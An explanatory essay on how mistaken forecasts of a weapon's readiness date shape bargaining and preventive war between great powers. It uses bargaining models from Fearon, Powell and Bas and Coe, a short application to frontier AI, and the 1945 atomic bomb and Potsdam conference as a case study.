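# How Wrong Expectations About When a Weapon Will Be Ready Affect Bargaining Between Great Powers

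## What a readiness date is and why negotiators care about it

A readiness date is when a state can use a new technology for a stated purpose, such as a first test, a usable weapon or a deployed force. Nobody knows the date in advance, so negotiators work from a guess. In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, wondered whether the atomic bomb would be ready when President Truman met Stalin in July. Stimson believed that the bomb, if ready, would be the "master card" in American diplomacy, according to the summary of his diary entry in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005).

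States bargain partly on what they expect to be able to do later. A government that expects to have a decisive weapon next year may put off a settlement until then. A government that expects its rival to get the weapon may hurry to settle, start a race or attack. If the expected date is wrong, any of these choices can be a mistake, even though it made sense given what the government believed. Governments have made such mistakes over bombs, missiles and missile defences, and the United States and China could make them over frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time).

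An early error is the belief that a technology will be ready sooner than it actually will be, and a late error is the belief that it will be ready later. The developer is the state that the technology is expected to strengthen.

### Bargaining when one side is about to grow stronger

War is expensive, so two governments ought to do better by agreeing beforehand on whatever the war would have settled. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two people dividing $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, at a cost of $20 each, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Neither should accept less than $30, and any split from $30/$70 to $70/$30 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, which is $40 wide because the two together save $40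 by not fighting.

The problem is harder when relative strength changes over time. Suppose the same two people have to divide $100 every year for ten years, and the winner of a fight takes all the money still to come. At even odds, a fight in the first year is worth $480 to each (half of $1,000, less the $20 cost of fighting). Equal shares every year are worth $500, so both prefer peace. Now suppose both know that from the second year onwards one of them will win a fight nine times out of ten. Such a change in what each side could win by force is called a power shift. After the shift, the stronger person can expect $790 from fighting over the remaining $900 and will accept no less, which leaves the other at most $110 for nine years. Even if the weaker person also gets all of the first year's $100, the total is only $210, so they would do better to fight at once for an expected $480.

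The person who is about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise equal shares for good, even though both people would be better off if the promise held. Nothing will stop the stronger person from asking for more once the odds have changed, and both can see that from the start. States face the same difficulty, called the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to ask for more later, because no court or police force can make it keep its word. Its rival may therefore consider a preventive attack, which is meant to stop another state from becoming stronger later. The attacker need not expect an invasion. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown.

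*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general condition for this failure. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace preserves. In the ten-year example, the stronger person's expected payoff from fighting jumps by $310, from $480 to $790, while peace saves only $40. A slow rise in strength is less dangerous because the rising side can still offer enough at each step to make peace worthwhile.

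The date of the jump matters as well as its size. If the jump comes in the sixth year instead of the second, the person who is going to weaken has no reason to hurry. Taking equal shares for four years and then fighting in the fifth, still at even odds, yields the same $480 as fighting today, and in the meantime the jump might be delayed or cancelled. Someone who wrongly expected the jump in the second year would start a fight four years before they needed to decide.

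In this theory, states act on their beliefs about future power. That makes the theory hard to test, because historians and statisticians can usually observe how strong a state was but not how strong its rivals thought it would become. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* gives this as the reason quantitative tests have proved difficult.

### What "ready" can mean

A readiness date is of little use unless it is clear what will be ready by then. Scientists first prove the principle behind a new weapon, and engineers then test a device. Later the armed forces have one usable weapon, then a stockpile, and finally a deployed force with the crews and the aircraft or missiles to reach an enemy. Years can pass between these stages. In the spring of 1947, well into its nuclear monopoly, the United States probably had the parts for about seven bombs, but none was fully assembled.

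A forecast of when a weapon will be ready can refer to different milestones. Gordin calls this the problem of specification in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a history of American forecasts of the Soviet bomb. "Five years", a popular answer in the late 1940s, could mean five years until Soviet scientists had the basic knowledge, a working reactor, a first test, a sizeable stockpile or a means of striking the American heartland. Most forecasters didn't say which they meant. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was more specific than most when he briefed the War Department in September 1945. He allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if the Soviet Union made a major effort, or seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. Even so, a listener could accurately have quoted his estimate as three years, five or ten.

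Suppose two advisers in 1945 both say the Soviet Union will have the bomb in "five years". One means a first test in 1950. The other means a force of bombers in 1950 and assumes a first test in 1947. If their president wants a treaty before the first Soviet test, the first forecast leaves five years to negotiate and the second leaves two. The starting point can also shift. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, by which time they meant five years from whenever they were speaking.

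Engineers partly resolve the ambiguity of "ready" by grading how mature a technology is. The US Department of Defense (2010) uses nine readiness levels. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. At level 7, they have demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in real missions. Two analysts who both predict "level 7 by 1950" therefore mean the same milestone. But the scale doesn't measure quantity. A state with one proven weapon and a state with a thousand can both be at level 9, and they will not get the same terms from a rival.

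Estimates from 2025 of when Iran could build a nuclear weapon show how much a readiness date depends on the definition of "ready". Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, they drew different conclusions from shared intelligence, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. US analysts thought that Iran would need one to two weeks to produce enough weapon-grade uranium, and at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought that Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. CSIS attributes the difference to the Americans estimating the time needed for a deliverable weapon and the Israelis the time needed for a rudimentary one.

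Other definitions of readiness gave other dates, so nearly all of the estimates can be true at once. CNN reported a US assessment that Iran was up to three years away from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target of its choosing. President Trump said "weeks away". Sherman (2025), who checked that statement for PolitiFact, found that Iran had been close to bomb-grade uranium, but that experts put a launch-ready bomb anywhere from months to two years off.

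They also shared an unstated condition, that Iran's leaders would first order a weapon built. US intelligence did not believe that Iran was building one, so "three months" meant three months after an order that its leaders had not given and might never give. Such a figure is easily mistaken for a calendar date. Still, definitions do not fully explain the decision to attack. CSIS also describes differences in doctrine and tolerance for risk, and the United States bombed Iran too, even though its estimates were longer.

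In bargaining, what counts as "ready" depends on what the negotiator fears or hopes for. A successful test may be enough to change the mood at a conference, but a general planning a campaign needs a stockpile. A government considering a preventive attack has an earlier deadline than either, because it must act while an attack would still work, for instance before the rival moves its equipment too deep underground for bombs to reach.

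### Four ways to be wrong about a date

A state can expect its own technology, or a rival's, too early or too late. The table gives the effect that the bargaining argument predicts in each case, all else equal.

| | Early error (expects it sooner than it comes) | Late error (expects it later than it comes) |
|---|---|---|
| **One's own technology** | Holds out for better terms, postpones talks and turns down offers it will later miss. | Settles too soon and too cheaply, and pays for help it will not need. |
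| **A rival's technology** | Makes concessions to lock in a deal, rushes its own programme or launches a preventive attack. | Assumes that its lead will last, and puts off limits it will later want. |

Expecting a rival's weapon to be ready sooner than it will be is the mistake most likely to start a war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows why even careful governments can make this mistake. If a state's military investments are perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive attack is enough to deter it from making them, and peace holds. If the state can hide them, it may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is finished. Its adversaries know this and may strike without conclusive evidence, sometimes hitting a state that was not arming at all.

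By contrast, expecting a rival's weapon later than it will actually be ready keeps the peace for a while, because a government that does not see a power shift coming has no reason to attack. Later, the government has to bargain with a stronger opponent, after the chance to secure limits in exchange for small concessions has passed.

Mistakes about one's own technology are harder to find in the historical record. When a government expects its weapon too early, it leaves some trace, such as a postponed conference or a rejected offer, but when it expects the weapon too late, the main effect is that it doesn't make certain demands, which diplomats rarely record.

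The effect of a wrong date also depends on whether the other side believes it. Suppose a developer expects its weapon within a year, but the weapon is really ten years off. If the rival believes the same date, the two may well strike a lopsided deal in which the rival makes concessions because of a power shift that does not come. The shared error can also lead to a needless war. If the rival has the right date, deadlock is more likely, because the rival will see no reason to make concessions and the developer will take the refusal for stubbornness.

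Fearon argues that the two governments don't simply share what they know because each has a motive to mislead the other. A developer gains leverage if its rival thinks the weapon is close, but it also risks a preventive attack, so it may exaggerate its progress at one point and say nothing at another. Soviet officials did both. They hinted in 1947 that they already had the secret of the bomb, and after their first test in 1949 they said nothing. Gordin thinks they did both because they feared an American strike. A rival that knows about these motives will discount whatever it hears, even if it is true.

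### Wrong dates, bad luck and wrong beliefs about power

A good forecast of a readiness date gives a range of possible dates and a probability for each. Unlikely dates sometimes come up, so a surprise does not prove that anyone made an error. Weapons given a one-in-ten chance of arriving within a year should do so about one time in ten. An early error means putting too much probability on near dates, given the evidence at the time, and a late error means putting too much on distant ones.

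In September 1948, Gordin reports, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a first Soviet test and mid-1953 as the probable one. The test came in August 1949, before even the earliest date. A test in 1951 would have missed the probable date by two years, but the forecast would still have been reasonable. The 1949 test is much better evidence that the CIA erred by expecting the bomb too late. Still, one miss rarely shows whether a forecaster reasoned badly or was unlucky, so historians have to look at what the forecaster knew and ignored. The distinction matters in practice because better intelligence can correct an error, but only an agreement that tolerates surprises helps against bad luck.

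A government can also be right about the date but wrong about what the technology will do. In the ten-year example, suppose the person who is about to weaken attacks in the first year because they expect the other's chance of winning to jump to 90 percent in the second. The jump would have come on time, but only to 55 percent. With a shift that small, the two could have divided the money in a way both preferred to fighting.

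Errors about power can close the bargaining range even when the balance of power is not about to change. In Fearon's original example, two people must divide $100. If each is certain of winning a fight, each values fighting at $80, and no division gives both of them that much. Fearon notes that military analysts in different countries can reach different conclusions about a technology's likely impact simply because the world is complicated.

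Errors about a weapon's readiness date and errors about its power can cancel out, as when a government expects a weapon too soon but underrates it. A government usually learns that it had the date wrong when the weapon appears or the expected date passes without it. But it can misjudge the weapon's power for years after a successful test, because a test shows that the weapon works and much less about how it would affect the course of a war.

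Arguments about AI often confuse when it will arrive with how much it will change the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as advanced AI that can match or exceed human abilities, could tempt states into war. They make the question conditional on AGI radically altering the global balance of power. A forecaster could be right that AGI is two years away and still be wrong about its effect on that balance. A government that acted on both predictions might then attack a rival, or make large concessions to one, because it expected a shift in power that AGI would not bring.

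## How an expected date changes what each side will accept

In the ten-year example, both people knew that the odds would change in the second year, but governments seldom know the timing so precisely. A rival's weapon might be ready next year or in fifteen years, and what a government will accept in the meantime depends on how likely it thinks an early date is. With a formal model of bargaining, one can calculate how much a change in that belief affects what the government will accept.

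### From a known date to a yearly chance

Fearon also solves the problem for two states that divide a benefit every year with no end date. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. Both states care somewhat less about the future than about the present, so a benefit next year is worth only δ times the same benefit today (δ, the discount factor, is a number below 1, such as 0.9). The most that the rising state can do to avoid an attack is to give up everything this year, because from next year it will take whatever its new strength allows. Even that is not enough if

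δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's one-off cost of fighting. A one-off cost counts for little against benefits that go on for ever, so very patient states in this version fight over almost any shift. Powell instead lets war destroy a fraction d of the benefits in every year. Very patient states then fight only if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the size of the shift. If war destroyed a fifth of everything at stake, the shift would have to exceed 25 percentage points.

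Both results assume that the date is known. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) treats it as uncertain. In its model, State A has a new technology that State B is trying to get. B has a fixed probability of succeeding in each period, and success permanently improves its odds in a war. Until then, B can offer A everything, but it can't credibly promise to stay generous afterwards. Whether the offer satisfies A depends on both the size and the likelihood of the shift. Even a very large shift does not lead to war if A thinks it is unlikely for years to come.

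As Bas and Coe point out, A may therefore attack when B would never have succeeded, or sit still just before B does.

One of Bas and Coe's examples is the Musket Wars, which Maori tribes fought in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. European ships brought muskets to the northern coast first. The tribes there expected their rivals to get guns soon and attacked while they were still ahead. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe read the attacks as preventive. The timing fits, but they also mention that muskets made attacking easier and that potatoes, another European import, could feed a war party on a long march. A tribe with guns might have raided a tribe without them simply because it could now win with few losses.

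### The price of peace at different dates

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the expected date affects the terms of a deal. Each year, State A and State B, which is developing the technology, divide a benefit worth 1. A would win a war with probability p today and p − Δ once the technology is ready. The winner keeps the whole benefit permanently, and the war reduces A's payoff by c in every later year. B makes the offers, so it never gives A more than is needed to stop A from fighting. The arrival rate, λ, is the believed chance per year that the technology becomes ready. The expected wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 0.1 means ten years.

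Fighting today is worth p − c a year to A, or (p − c)/(1 − δ) in total. Once the technology is ready, fighting is worth only (p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ), and B will offer A exactly that. If A keeps the peace for one more year, it receives some share x now and takes the risk that the technology arrives before it can act again. A is equally well off fighting or waiting when

x + δ[λ(p − Δ − c) + (1 − λ)(p − c)]/(1 − δ) = (p − c)/(1 − δ)

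which simplifies to

x = p − c + δλΔ/(1 − δ)

The first part, p − c, is what A could get by force. The rest compensates A for the risk that its position collapses next year. B cannot give away more than the whole benefit, so no peaceful deal exists if x is greater than 1. When λ is 1, so that the technology is certain to arrive next year, this condition is the same as Fearon's, with the yearly cost of war converted into a single sum.

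Let p = 0.6, c = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.3. A's price is then 0.5 + 2.7λ.

| Expected wait | Arrival rate λ | Share A needs each year until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrives | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 0.05 | 0.635 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| About 5.4 years | 0.185 | 1.00 |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 1.175, so A attacks |

Suppose the technology is ten years off. If A knows this, B can keep the peace by conceding 0.77 a year. If A believes the wait is four years, nothing B can offer is enough, and A attacks. In other cases, an estimate that is too early still allows peace but requires B to concede more. If A expects ten years and the truth is twenty, B has to concede 0.77 a year, when 0.635 would have been enough had A known the truth.

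Expecting the weapon too late hurts A instead. If A expects it in ten years but it will be ready in four, A accepts 0.77 of the benefit a year and doesn't fight. Accepting is worth about 3.75 years of the whole benefit to A, while fighting would have been worth 5. A discovers the error when the weapon appears.

The threshold of 5.4 years is not a constant of international politics. It moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

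| Change to the illustration | A attacks if it expects a wait shorter than |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 years |
| Both states are more patient (δ = 0.95) | 11.4 years |
| War costs A three times as much (c = 0.3) | 3.9 years |
| The shift is half as large (Δ = 0.15) | 2.7 years |
| A keeps the gains from peace after arrival, and war also costs B 0.1 a year | 1.8 years |

The last row follows the bargaining model in Bas and Coe, in which the declining state holds the entire benefit when the technology arrives and gives up only enough to stop the other from fighting. It therefore loses less when the technology arrives and can tolerate a much closer date. Real negotiations presumably fall between the two arrangements. Both arrangements have a threshold, and an error about the date does the most damage when it moves A across that threshold.

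### When the two sides expect different dates

So far only A's belief has mattered, because B was always willing to pay. But B also has a limit. Suppose war would cost B 0.1 a year too. Fighting today is then worth 0.3 a year to B (a 0.4 chance of winning, less the cost), or 3 in total. Once its technology is ready, B can keep 0.8 a year, which is worth 8 in total. If B expects to wait 20 years, conceding a share x for one more year is worth

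1 − x + 0.9(0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 3) = 3.925 − x

B prefers this to fighting only if x is at most 0.925. If A expects the technology in six years, A demands 0.95, and the deal fails.

The two sides could reach a deal if they agreed on either date. If both expect 20 years, A asks for 0.635 and B would concede up to 0.925. If both expect six, A asks for 0.95 and B would concede everything to last until it is strong. But when A expects six years and B expects 20, A still asks for 0.95 and B will concede only 0.925, because A wants compensation for a shift that B thinks is far off. The result is war whichever side is right, caused by B's overestimate of how long its own technology will take if the true wait is six years, or by A's underestimate if it is 20.

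The opposite disagreement does not threaten peace. If B expects its technology in six years and A expects B to have it in 20, A asks for little and B would willingly concede more.

Disagreement has to be quite large to cause war by itself, at least with these numbers. The most B will concede is 0.7 + 4.5λ, which reaches 1, the whole benefit, when B expects a wait of 15 years. If B expects success any sooner, it will concede whatever A asks. If B expects 20 years, disagreement alone causes war only when A expects between about 5.4 and 6.4 years. Below 5.4 years, A would attack even if B agreed with its estimate. If B thinks its programme is hopeless, it will concede at most 0.7, and the range over which disagreement causes war widens to between 5.4 and 13.5 years.

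A might reasonably infer from B's refusal that B expects to wait more than six years for a decisive weapon, since B should be willing to concede 0.95 if the wait were only six years. But if B is close to success, it has a motive to hide that. Bas and Coe show that if A cannot verify B's reports on its progress, B will always report slow progress and A will ignore the reports. Comprehensive inspections can inform A, and B may want them if its programme really is slow.

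History gives little reason to expect that refusals alone will correct a wrong date. Fearon looked for cases in which leaders concluded from an adversary's tough stance that they were less likely to win a war than they had thought, and he knew of no clear one, although leaders very often revise their view of how willing an adversary is to fight.

Better information does not always prevent war either. If B convinced A that the technology was really four years away, the two would agree about the date, but A would attack. Powell makes a similar point about Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. That is hard to explain if war comes only from uncertainty.

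### Watching a programme whose progress is hidden

A constant arrival rate is a simplification, because most weapons programmes become more likely to succeed as scientists solve more problems. Bas and Coe therefore also let the chance of success rise over time. They find that A's case for attacking grows stronger each year, but A may still prefer to put off the costs of war while the programme's chance of success is low. In that case, A watches the programme and plans to attack when success looks close.

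This is a gamble, because B may get lucky and finish while A still thinks it has time. A historian might then conclude that A had been willing to live with B's weapon, when A had meant to attack and missed its chance. Bas and Coe suggest this as one possible reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test.

A developer has reason to hide its progress even when everyone knows that the programme exists. If A could see every step, it would know when B was a year from success. λ would then be 1, the least A would accept in the illustration would be 3.2, and A would certainly attack. If A sees nothing and puts the chance at 5 percent every year, it will accept 0.635 for as long as it holds that belief. Secrecy spreads A's estimate over many possible dates, so no single year looks urgent.

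Debs and Monteiro study a different secret, whether the rival has decided to build the weapon at all. The United States got this wrong about Iraq in 2003. In their account, most large and rapid power shifts come from deliberate military investment, whereas earlier models treated them as a by-product of economic growth. Bas and Coe point out that the developer in such models gets only one try, so it has no further progress to hide once the other side has discovered the programme.

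*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a later model by Bas and Coe, includes both kinds of secret. A weapons programme must pass through an early stage and then a late one. The observing state sometimes receives a signal that reveals the stage, and it grows more suspicious with each year that passes without one. If a signal shows an early-stage programme, the observer's suspicion falls and then starts to build again. If it shows a late-stage programme, the observer attacks at once.

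Suppose an early-stage programme has a 10 percent chance each year of reaching the late stage, and a late-stage programme has a 20 percent chance each year of producing a weapon. By Bas and Coe's formula, an observer who has seen no weapon should put the probability that the programme has reached the late stage at 8 percent after one year, 26 percent after five years and 36 percent after ten. The probability never exceeds 44 percent, because a programme that had been in the late stage for long would probably have produced a weapon already.

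If the losses from war are small enough relative to the coming shift in power, the observer attacks when its suspicion passes some threshold. If that happens after ten silent years, there is a 64 percent chance that the programme is still in its early stage. In that case, people would probably call this an early error in hindsight, but the observer's estimate was correct given what it could see.

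There is some evidence that governments do behave this way. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases in peacetime. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases where estimates put a nuclear programme less than four years from success, and in 1.9 percent where success seemed further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the estimate was short. Still, even short estimates rarely led to an attack. Some of the association may also arise because a government that already wants to attack has a motive to favour short estimates.

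Bas and Coe conclude from their 2016 model that efforts to delay nuclear programmes, such as sabotage, or to monitor them better may sometimes encourage the proliferation they are meant to prevent. Both can reassure a government watching a rival's programme. If that government learns that the programme is behind schedule, it will be slower to attack, and the rival may use the extra time to finish a weapon.

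### When the developer prefers to wait

The expected date also affects whether the developer settles a dispute now or waits until it is stronger. Suppose B could settle today for a permanent share s. If it waits, it gets only q a year until its technology is ready, but it can then settle for s + Δ.

Waiting one more year costs B the difference s − q. In return it gets a chance λ of an extra Δ every year from then on, which is worth δλΔ/(1 − δ) today. B therefore waits if

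λ > (1 − δ)(s − q)/(δΔ)

With s = 0.5, q = 0.3 and the same δ and Δ as before, the right-hand side is about 0.074, so B waits for any weapon it expects within about 13.5 years. B is willing to leave the dispute open that long because it gives up only 0.2 a year for a chance at a gain worth 2.7. If the open dispute left B with only 0.1 a year, it would wait only for a weapon it expected within 6.75 years.

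Because λ stays constant, B's reasoning is the same every year. A developer that expects to wait five years, and still has no weapon after five, expects to wait five more. Forecasters in the late 1940s followed the same pattern when they kept saying "five years." A real government would eventually lose some confidence, but it might do so late.

B loses value whether it expects the technology too early or too late. A settlement today is worth 5 in total to B. If B holds out because it expects the technology in five years, but the true wait is 30, its position is worth about 4.15, roughly a sixth less than the settlement. If B expects to wait 30 years, but the true wait is five, it takes the settlement and gives up a position worth about 6.2.

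Unlike the earlier calculation, this one assumes that a settlement lasts even after B has grown stronger. If B could reopen it at any time, it would have no reason to wait, because it could take 0.5 now and ask for 0.8 later. Waiting makes sense for agreements that are hard to undo, such as one on a border that both armies have fortified. Making agreements binding would remove A's reason for a preventive attack, but it would also give B a reason to delay signing.

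Waiting must also be acceptable to A, which holds 0.7 while the dispute is open. By the earlier formula, A needs more than 0.7 once it expects the technology within 13.5 years. B begins to prefer waiting at the same threshold because, with these numbers, B gains from waiting exactly what A loses. If both expect the same date within that period, A would rather fight than leave the dispute open. B can safely wait only if A thinks the technology is further away than that, or if A cannot attack for some other reason.

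A developer can bargain over the programme itself. The 2012 model excludes this by assuming that neither state could monitor the other well enough to enforce arms control. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that a deal can stop a nuclear programme only if the alternative is damaging conflict. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success, and unlikely in between. An early deal is backed by the threat of sanctions and a late one by the threat of immediate conflict, yet the late deal also has to be more generous to the developer. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and continue its programme.

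The other side agrees to a late deal because it believes the programme is nearly finished. If it expects the weapon too soon, the developer can therefore get a generous deal for a programme that was making no progress. The same mistake can lead to an attack if the two sides fail to agree in time.

### When a wrong date does little harm

Many wrong dates have no serious effect. If A expects the weapon in 12 years and it will really take 20, both dates are on the peaceful side of the threshold, and the error changes only the least A will accept. When the technology is distant, an error barely changes even that minimum. In the illustration, cutting the expected wait from 100 years to 50 raises it by less than 0.03, while cutting the wait from ten years to six raises it by 0.18.

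The date also stops mattering if the shift is small. With the numbers above, a shift of less than about 5.6 percentage points never leads to an attack, even if A is certain that the shift will come next year. In Bas and Coe's version, in which A keeps the gains from peace, the date affects the choice between war and peace only if the shift exceeds the two states' combined yearly costs of war, which are 20 points here.

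The illustration also shows that a gradual shift is much safer than a sudden one. Suppose A's chance of winning is certain to fall by 30 percentage points, starting next year. If it falls all at once, A's minimum demand is 3.2, which is more than B can give, and war follows. If it falls by 3 points a year for ten years, A's minimum demand starts at 0.77 and then declines, and B can meet it every time. A government that mistakes the gradual decline for the sudden one may fight a war because it has the pace wrong, even though it has the starting date right. For a technology that armed forces adopt slowly, an error about the date of the first prototype may matter less than an error about how fast deployment follows.

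Errors can also offset each other when both states are developing the technology. Bas and Coe calculate the expected shift in power by weighing the chances that A gets the technology first, that B does and that both do. If the two states are evenly matched and equally likely to succeed, the expected shift is zero whatever the date. Even if both wrongly believed the technology was three years away instead of 15, neither would expect to lose power on average.

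But an even race can still be dangerous. Each state may fear that the other will get the technology first and attack to protect its lead, and that fear can be a reason to fight before either has it. Bas and Coe apply this idea to the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes. One recent interpretation is that Israel saw Egyptian troop movements into Sinai as preparation for an attack on its nuclear programme, though Bas and Coe acknowledge that historians dispute this.

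### What the illustration leaves out

In the illustration, B compensates A with something like money, which doesn't affect the military balance. Often, though, states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon argues that Finland refused largely because it feared he might use them to press for more. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, states can avoid war through a series of such concessions if each one changes the balance only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance sharply.

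Fearon suggests that a rising state could avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Bas and Coe doubt that such transfers would work for a very important technology. If B, the rising state, handed over territory, it would still be on course to get the technology, so A would soon want more, and B might have to give up so much that it endangered its own survival. The disagreement seems to depend on what B gives up. Giving up territory would not stop the coming shift in power, but limiting the programme itself would shrink or delay the shift, provided that A could verify B's compliance.

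The two states in the illustration also divide a fixed benefit, so whatever one gains the other loses. Real governments are often unsure how far their interests conflict. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that responds to a rising one with limited containment. Containment reduces what a hostile rising state can gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In that model, the declining state can learn enough to refrain from preventive war even when the power shift is large. Expecting B's weapon in four years would then alarm A only if A also knew that B's aims were incompatible with its own.

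Finally, "State A" is made up of many people, with different values of λ. Powell describes wars that arise because factions within a country cannot commit to a division of power among themselves, even though the country as a whole would have been better off at peace. Leaders may also suffer less from war than their citizens do, a possibility that Fearon sets aside. In the formula, a leader whose own c is lower will attack even when the expected date is further away.

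Domestic politics can also distort the forecast. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and advisers often treat their information about an opponent's military as more precise than it is, especially when they leave diplomats out of the estimating or when the leader has no combat experience. This false precision can make war more likely. If leaders are also too sure of dates, the damage could be considerable even when their average forecast is right. A government that sees a steady 10 percent chance each year that the technology will arrive expects to wait ten years, and it will accept 0.77 throughout the wait. A government that is sure the technology will arrive in exactly ten years asks for only 0.5 at first, but it attacks in the last year before that date.

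## Waiting for one's own weapon: the atomic bomb and the Potsdam Conference

In the spring of 1945 the United States was the developer, and it expected to have its new weapon within months. Germany was collapsing, Japan was still fighting, and Washington and Moscow had begun to quarrel over Poland and the Balkans. President Truman put off his first meeting with Stalin until July, when scientists expected to test the atomic bomb. Many of the forecasts and diaries survive, so historians can compare what American officials expected of the bomb with how they acted.

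### Paying for Soviet help at Yalta

The first forecasts were much too early. In June 1942 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, predicted a bomb by early 1944, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Groves was later more cautious. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that he forecast a uranium bomb for 1 August 1945 when he briefed General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and that he also hoped for plutonium bombs in the first half of that year. Groves and Stimson briefed President Roosevelt on the project at the White House on 30 December 1944, according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*.

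Five weeks later Roosevelt met Stalin at Yalta, in Crimea. Stalin agreed to enter the war against Japan two to three months after Germany's defeat. In return, Roosevelt promised him southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and special rights in the ports and railways of Manchuria. Bernstein (1975) explains in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* that American planners were counting on a Soviet attack to pin down the Japanese army in Manchuria, so that Japan could not bring those troops home to resist an invasion.

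Roosevelt was therefore making concessions for help that would arrive in about the same month that Groves expected the bomb. Groves's date was right, but Roosevelt's advisers weren't confident enough in the bomb to plan around it, so the concessions were not the result of a late error. Byrnes, who would soon be Truman's secretary of state, suspected as late as March 1945 that the project was a boondoggle, and Admiral William Leahy often said that the bomb would not work. Stimson later wrote that a merely probable bomb had seemed "a weak reed on which to rely".

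More confidence in the bomb might not have limited Soviet gains in East Asia by much. In May the State Department asked Stimson whether Soviet help was worth keeping Roosevelt's promises about the region. Stimson replied that the Soviets would enter the war for their own reasons and on their own schedule, and that they could take most of what they had been promised by force.

At Yalta, Roosevelt mentioned neither the bomb nor the loan that the Soviets wanted, which left both available for later bargaining. He and Stimson had agreed on 31 December not to tell the Soviets about the bomb until the United States could get "a real quid pro quo".

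### Groves's schedule and what happened

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Eleven days later Groves wrote a memorandum, *Atomic Fission Bombs* (Groves, 1945), for the new president's first full briefing on the bomb. It described two designs. The gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. The implosion bomb uses high explosives to squeeze a small sphere of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. Groves based his plans on the gun-type bomb, which he considered more certain and more powerful, and he saw no need to test it first.

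| Groves's forecast, 23 April 1945 | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First gun-type bomb ready about 1 August | Its parts were on Tinian, the Pacific base, by 30 July; bad weather delayed the attack on Hiroshima until 6 August | Almost none |
| Second gun-type bomb before the end of the year | The war ended first | Impossible to judge |
| Implosion bomb in late spring (a hope Groves had already given up) | First test on 16 July, first use on 9 August | Early, by about two months |
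| First implosion test in early July | 16 July | Early, by a week or two |
| Implosion bombs for use from late August, one every ten days | First use on 9 August; next one due after 17 or 18 August | Late, by about two weeks |

The scientists postponed the test in small steps. In March they were aiming for 4 July, but on 9 June they moved the date to 13 July, and on 30 June to 16 July. After the test, production ran ahead of schedule. On 10 August Groves (1945) told Marshall that the next implosion bomb, which he had promised for the first good weather after 24 August, would be ready about a week sooner.

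By the spring of 1945, Groves could predict when a bomb would be ready to within about two weeks, though his dates were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. He was much less accurate about the force of the implosion bomb, which he put at 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. After the test, Groves (1945), in *The Test*, raised the figure to at least 15,000 to 20,000 tons. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, had picked 300 tons in the scientists' betting pool.

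### Putting off the conference

On 14 May Stimson told John McCloy, his assistant secretary, that the United States held a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow, as Burr reports from Stimson's diary. The Soviets needed American help and industry, and the Americans would soon have a unique weapon. The next day Stimson wrote in his diary that it was "a terrible thing to gamble with such high stakes in diplomacy" without the "master card" in hand. He advised Truman to leave East Asian questions unsettled until after the test.

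Truman seems to have agreed. On 21 May he spoke to Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union. Davies wrote in his diary that Truman wanted to delay the talks with Stalin and Churchill until July because the test would have taken place by then. According to Stimson's diary, Truman told him much the same on 6 June. But on 15 May Truman had given a different reason, that he needed time to work on the budget.

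Historians disagree about which reason mattered. Bernstein thinks it was the bomb. His reason is that Truman had no need to mention the bomb to Davies, who favoured friendship with Moscow and was not pressing for a delay. According to Burr's summary, Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny that the timing had anything to do with using the bomb to intimidate the Soviets.

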